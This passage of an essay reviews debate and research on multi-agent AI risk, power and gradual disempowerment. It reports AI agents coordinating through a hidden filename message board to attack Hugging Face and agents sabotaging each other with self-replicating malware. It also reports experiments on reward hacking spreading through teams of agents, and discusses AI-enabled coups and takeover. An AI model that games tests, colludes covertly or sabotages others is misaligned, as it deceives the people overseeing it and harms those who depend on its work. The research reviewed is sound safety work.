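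Critch and Christiano did not disagree much on this practical question. Critch had said he hoped his correction would not significantly harm focused work on alignment, and that he would like about ten people to work for Christiano at ARC. He had conceded that the community is better than the average AI researcher at thinking about bargaining. Christiano agreed that the community spends less time on shifting power, said he was sympathetic to both activities, and acknowledged that people who dislike doing politics may come to dislike talking about it. But he thought the altruistic case for additional work on conflict analysis was stronger.

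They still disagreed about whether the community was also weak at conflict analysis, and whether its avoidance of power-shifting was a mistake. The evidence for a gap in power-shifting is better, if only because both men accept that it exists. Christiano described his own avoidance of it as an explicit decision to look for outcomes that benefit everyone and to reduce the chance of disasters in which nobody gets what they want. Others have given similar reasons. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether people in AI safety should become better at winning power struggles and rejects this as uncooperative. It also warns that trying to control others will very likely backfire. Even if these are bad reasons for avoiding power struggles, the people who give them have thought about how such struggles go.

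### "Power" or "bargaining"?

The commenter who preferred "bargaining dynamics" to "power dynamics" wanted what LessWrong readers call a gears-level model, one that shows how the parts of a system produce its behaviour. The commenter compared "power", as political scientists use it, to a principal component, a statistical summary of many measurements. In Christiano's terms, the new name would lead readers to analyse conflict and make it easier to overlook power-shifting, which Critch wanted the community to understand better.

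The person who replied that power is partly recursive doubted that models of this kind were enough. Suppose a general has 100 officers, and each obeys only if he expects at least 50 of the others to obey. They all obey if they all expect obedience, and none obey if they all expect desertion. The officers' weapons and preferences are the same in both cases, but the general has power only in the first. A false rumour that 60 officers have deserted could make the rest leave. The same person acknowledged that game theory has formal tools for such situations, but thought they were far from describing most of the important power dynamics in the world.

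Another commenter disagreed and recommended the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats, bargaining and how people coordinate without communicating. Schelling observed that people often settle on an option because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. This would explain why a general's title matters even though it cannot force anyone to act. So game theory can represent recursive power well enough in a small example. It is less useful to an outsider trying to learn what the officers currently expect of one another, which anyone trying to predict a mutiny would need to know.

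Bargaining is recursive too, a difficulty that renaming the subject would not remove. What one side demands depends on what it thinks the other will accept, which depends on what the other expects it to demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* advises researchers to start by asking what AI bargainers would plausibly believe about each other, rather than what would happen in a Nash equilibrium, where no party can do better by changing only its own strategy.

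"Power" can also be made precise. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* attempts to define it mathematically when there are several agents. Its main result is that as agents become more advanced, power becomes scarcer and closer to constant-sum, where one agent's gain is another's loss. But this result assumes that the agents' goals are completely opposed, and the two firms' goals are not, because both would gain by being careful together.

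"Bargaining" also leaves out some kinds of power. In a passage quoted by Fair Start Movement (2023), the political theorist Steven Lukes wrote that A also has power over B when A shapes B's "very wants", and suggested that this might be the supreme exercise of power. Standard models of bargaining take each side's wants as given, but manipulation often works by changing them. A community that studied only bargaining could therefore miss the kind of power that Critch thought its members feared most.

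John Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"*, a later essay, uses historical examples to distinguish three meanings of the word. Zhu Di, who became emperor of China in 1402, had dominance. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power after Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, though he had only 13 employees to command. Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer, simply got what he wanted. In 1774 he protected his family from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that year despite his wealth and authority.

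Wentworth guessed that highly capable AI systems would rely much less on dominance, which he saw as a crude evolved way for animals to avoid damaging fights. He expected them to coordinate through something more like markets, because prices pass information between many agents, whereas a hierarchy soon has to wait for the attention of whoever is at the top. One commenter thought he had this backwards, arguing that dominance underlies law, taxes and defence. The commenter defined dominance as a credible ability and willingness to impose costs on particular agents. Much of the disagreement comes from that definition, because Wentworth was thinking of submission and rank. He accepted that a single enforcer might still protect property and contracts while markets did most of the coordinating.

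Any of the three kinds of power could get the two firms out of their trap. A regulator could threaten them with a penalty, which is dominance in the commenter's sense. One firm could pay the other to be careful, if it could check that the other kept its word. Or an engineer could invent a thorough testing method that takes no extra time, so neither firm would gain by skipping it.

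## Has later work on AI and power borne Critch out?

Several people have counted research of roughly the kind Critch thought the community was neglecting. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was about making interactions between AI systems safe. The method may exaggerate the gap a little, because each paper went into only one category. DeepMind had also published research on multi-agent interaction in general, which the paper did not count as safety work.

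A more recent count covers three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers and labeled 2,328 as AI safety. It put 45 of those, or 1.9%, under multi-agent safety, compared with 657 under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. This count also misses some of the field, because much AI safety work appears in reports and blog posts instead of conference proceedings.

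Staff estimates suggest a larger share. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists six research agendas under "Multi-agent first" and estimates that they have 40 to 65 full-time workers in total. According to the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, which would make the share 7 to 11%. That is probably too high, because the review lists some people under several agendas (Critch appears in three). Some of the agendas are also mainly about whose values an AI system should follow. The two most directly about AI systems dealing with one another have 20 to 25 workers, or 3 to 4% of the field.

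Christiano's 2021 estimate of 10 to 20% covered more topics and a different group of people, so these figures don't show a decline or a rise. Shallow Review lists "Multi-agent first" as a new section for 2025, but its editors reorganised much of their classification that year.

There seems to be no comparable count of research on power. The closest is *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers. It found that 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Part of the difference arises because Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as research on harms to people and groups. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) covers papers that engage across the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Only six discussed the idea that individually safe systems may be unsafe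 together, the rarest theme in the collection. Around 14 to 16% discussed how racing between developers undermines safety, so competition between developers got more attention than interaction between their AI systems.

### Cooperative AI after 2020

Critch had hoped *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* would begin to clear the blind spot. That paper was largely about abilities that help agents cooperate, such as understanding one another and making credible commitments. Five years later, the field was paying more attention to what could go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they fail to work together despite having compatible goals. They collude when they work together against the interests of people who rely on them to stay independent. The report also lists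 seven factors that make these failures more likely, including commitment problems and differences in what each agent knows.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes trustworthy multi-agent interaction in its research agenda. It warns that developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle strategic interactions with competing agents.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a real incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. The agents set up a hidden message board using filenames, and some used exploits that others had posted there. One agent, in its written reasoning, gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups.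 He admits that his reading of this incident is somewhat speculative. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the tests, and the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

All those agents belonged to one company, so in ARCHES's terms this is closer to single/multi than to multi/multi. Anderson also describes an Anthropic experiment that comes nearer to Critch's concern. Anthropic gave several agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert a shared codebase into. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Each was pursuing its assigned task, much as the two firms' obedient AI systems would. But here too, one company had written all the instructions, and there were no rival principals to negotiate or retaliate.

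### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that groups need separate study. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

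When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats shown to three OpenAI models.

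| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, and the code shows them how to pass.

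Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in every network to cheat in each round. Among the other agents, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents gave no warnings, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated.

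The results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Some of the cheating in teams had nothing to do with teammates, since a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

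So testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat when working with other agents, which supports Critch's view that research on single systems leaves something out. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about teams of Claude models, and found that appointing one agent as safety lead and sharing a written safety specification helped. But all the agents in Vaid's experiments were on the same side, so we can learn little from them about what happens when agents represent people who want different things.

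### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) returns to the larger danger in Critch's stories about automated companies. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is one of its co-authors. The paper cites a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the general claim that AI could threaten humanity. Its central mechanism closely resembles Critch's: competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, and those that refuse lose ground to those that do.

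They add an explanation of why modern societies serve people as well as they do. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply because these institutions need them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI does the work. The effects can reinforce one another, as when companies that profit from automation use their money to lobby against limits on it.

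Redistribution alone might not solve the problem. Suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income, and automation then cuts their wages to 10. A transfer of 50 from the owners of the machines would restore the workers' income. But before automation they could withhold work worth 60 by going on strike, and now they can withhold only 10. Their income now depends on the government continuing to pay them, and they have much less ability to make it pay.

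Because the argument does not require any AI system to disobey its owner, it partly answers the objection that better single/single alignment would have prevented the disasters in Critch's earlier stories. However, it describes mechanisms without estimating their probability. People might keep their influence by owning shares in the machines, or by voting to protect it while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

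In Christiano's terms, this is mostly conflict analysis. It explains how competition could leave nearly everyone worse off, without recommending that a particular company or country win. Its remedies would still shift power, because protecting human influence means taking some influence away from whoever benefits from automation.

### Power without cooperation

Researchers who study extreme power concentration consider what happens if a small group controls AI systems that reliably do what it wants. They often start from the same loss of leverage. Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse to fire and officials who could delay an order. A general with an army of loyal machines doesn't have to worry, as the general with 100 officers does, that a rumour will cause desertions.

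A second route is AI research. If AI systems can speed up the development of better AI systems, a small lead could grow until one company or state has an overwhelming military or economic advantage. Tom Davidson, who has written about AI-enabled coups, points out that this closely resembles the standard story of an AI takeover. In both, somebody builds a superhuman AI system that then seizes power. The difference is whether it does so for itself or for a small group of people.

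Three proposed defences are meant to restore a kind of resistance that people used to provide. One is to require several people to authorise any consequential action by a military AI system. Another is to train AI systems to obey the law as well as their operators. The third is to give the systems in different institutions different allegiances so that they check each other.

This is much closer to what Christiano called power-shifting. The researchers study how AI changes the balance of power and try to change it back, although they want to keep power dispersed rather than win it for themselves. The work supports Critch's broad complaint that a community focused on alignment could overlook power, but it fits his narrow claim less well. He worried about too many principals competing, whereas a coup is dangerous because one principal no longer has effective competitors. Single/single alignment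 helps make that danger possible, since an army that disobeyed the plotters would be of little use to them.

The subject is still small. One researcher who works on it guessed in a LessWrong post that perhaps a dozen people do so full-time.

### Who uses the research

In a related LessWrong post from 2024, Critch argued that no advance in AI safety or alignment is helpful in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it. A company that learns to make an AI system do what people want will use the method to ship products faster, which speeds up AI development. A user can ask an obedient system to help build a dangerous one. Critch wanted technical researchers to model explicitly how other people would apply their ideas. He based this on what he had seen in about fifteen years of discussions about existential risk, and offered no general method for doing so.

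Some invented numbers show when such a model would change a decision. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, with disastrous results. If they keep control, there is a 20% chance that somebody deliberately uses it to cause a disaster. The total risk is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%. A new alignment method cuts the chance of losing control to 30%. If nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. But if the method also makes AI more useful to dangerous people, and the chance of deliberate disaster rises from 20% to 40%, the total becomes 58%. The method increases the total risk if it raises the chance of deliberate disaster above about 31%.

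A LessWrong moderator featured the post, calling its overall point true and important but doubting some of the examples. One reader objected that Critch had presented a particular set of beliefs about AI as the correction of a logical error. This reader argued that someone who thinks loss of control is a much bigger danger than obedience to the wrong people can reasonably expect work on obedience to help. Another called the post a straw man, saying that most researchers think their work is *likely* to help and already know that it can be misused. Someone else replied in effect that the point should be obvious but apparently isn't, since people still recommend any job labelled "safety" over any job labelled "capabilities".

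I think the critics are right that few researchers would endorse the myth as Critch stated it. But a researcher can agree that misuse is possible and still never estimate the second number, and Critch was trying to change that habit.

### Seeking power and understanding it

Richard Ngo's criticism seems to count against Critch's view. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its power whatever its members' motives are. It raises a lot of money, for example, and tries to gain influence in governments and companies. Ngo thought it did this more than comparable groups.

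The obvious objection is that every advocacy group raises money and lobbies. Ngo acknowledged that nobody gets much done without some power, but he had no measurements showing that AI safety is unusual. A community that believes it is trying to prevent human extinction may also have good reasons to seek more influence than a typical charity.

If Ngo is right, either Critch and Christiano were wrong to agree that the community avoids trying to shift power, or the community changed after 2021. Christiano and Ngo could also both be right, because Christiano was describing how people set their priorities, while Ngo was describing the effects of what they do. Someone can take a government job because it seems useful for safety, and recommend friends for the next vacancy, without thinking about the balance of power.

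So a community can seek power and still understand it poorly. Getting a seat on a board requires much less understanding than predicting what employees and investors will do when the board uses its authority. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included people with links to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. This is only one episode, and the directors may have understood the risk and taken it anyway, but it illustrates how formal power can fail when other people refuse to accept it. Ngo himself later called for more sociopolitical thinking in AI safety, which makes sense if the community had gained influence faster than it had learned how influence works.

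### Did events force the subject on everyone?

Growing interest in these topics could mean that a bias is wearing off, or that the world changed and everybody noticed. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues did not expect AI companies to become much more motivated to study multi-agent safety. Two years later, OpenAI gave a public talk about a coordinated attack by its own agents, and Anthropic published experiments on conflict between agents. Anthropic now thinks that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make interactions between agents go well. Companies that deploy many agents have a practical reason to study them, regardless of what their staff once thought about politics.

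Events don't explain all of this work, because some of it came first. Critch and Krueger published ARCHES in 2020, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared the same year, before companies deployed AI agents on a large scale. Hammond et al. warned about dangerous group behaviour before the Hugging Face attack. Several of these researchers had close ties to the community that Critch was criticising. This early work supports his judgement that the topic mattered, but it is much weaker evidence about why other people neglected it.

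Finding evidence of bias would require comparing people who had the same information. For example, one could divide AI safety researchers active in 2020 by how much time they spent on LessWrong and see which group started working on multi-agent problems first, but nobody seems to have done this. The conference count is only weak evidence. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers it counted had a link to an established AI safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the recent growth in AI safety research therefore came from outside the established organisations, so a change of views inside the community can't be the main reason for it.

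The researcher who guessed that a dozen people work on power concentration also thought that most people on LessWrong agree it is a large concern, and that many aren't sure what to do about it. This uncertainty is closer to Critch's observation that people tend to leave a problem alone until they can imagine a solution than it is to a blind spot.
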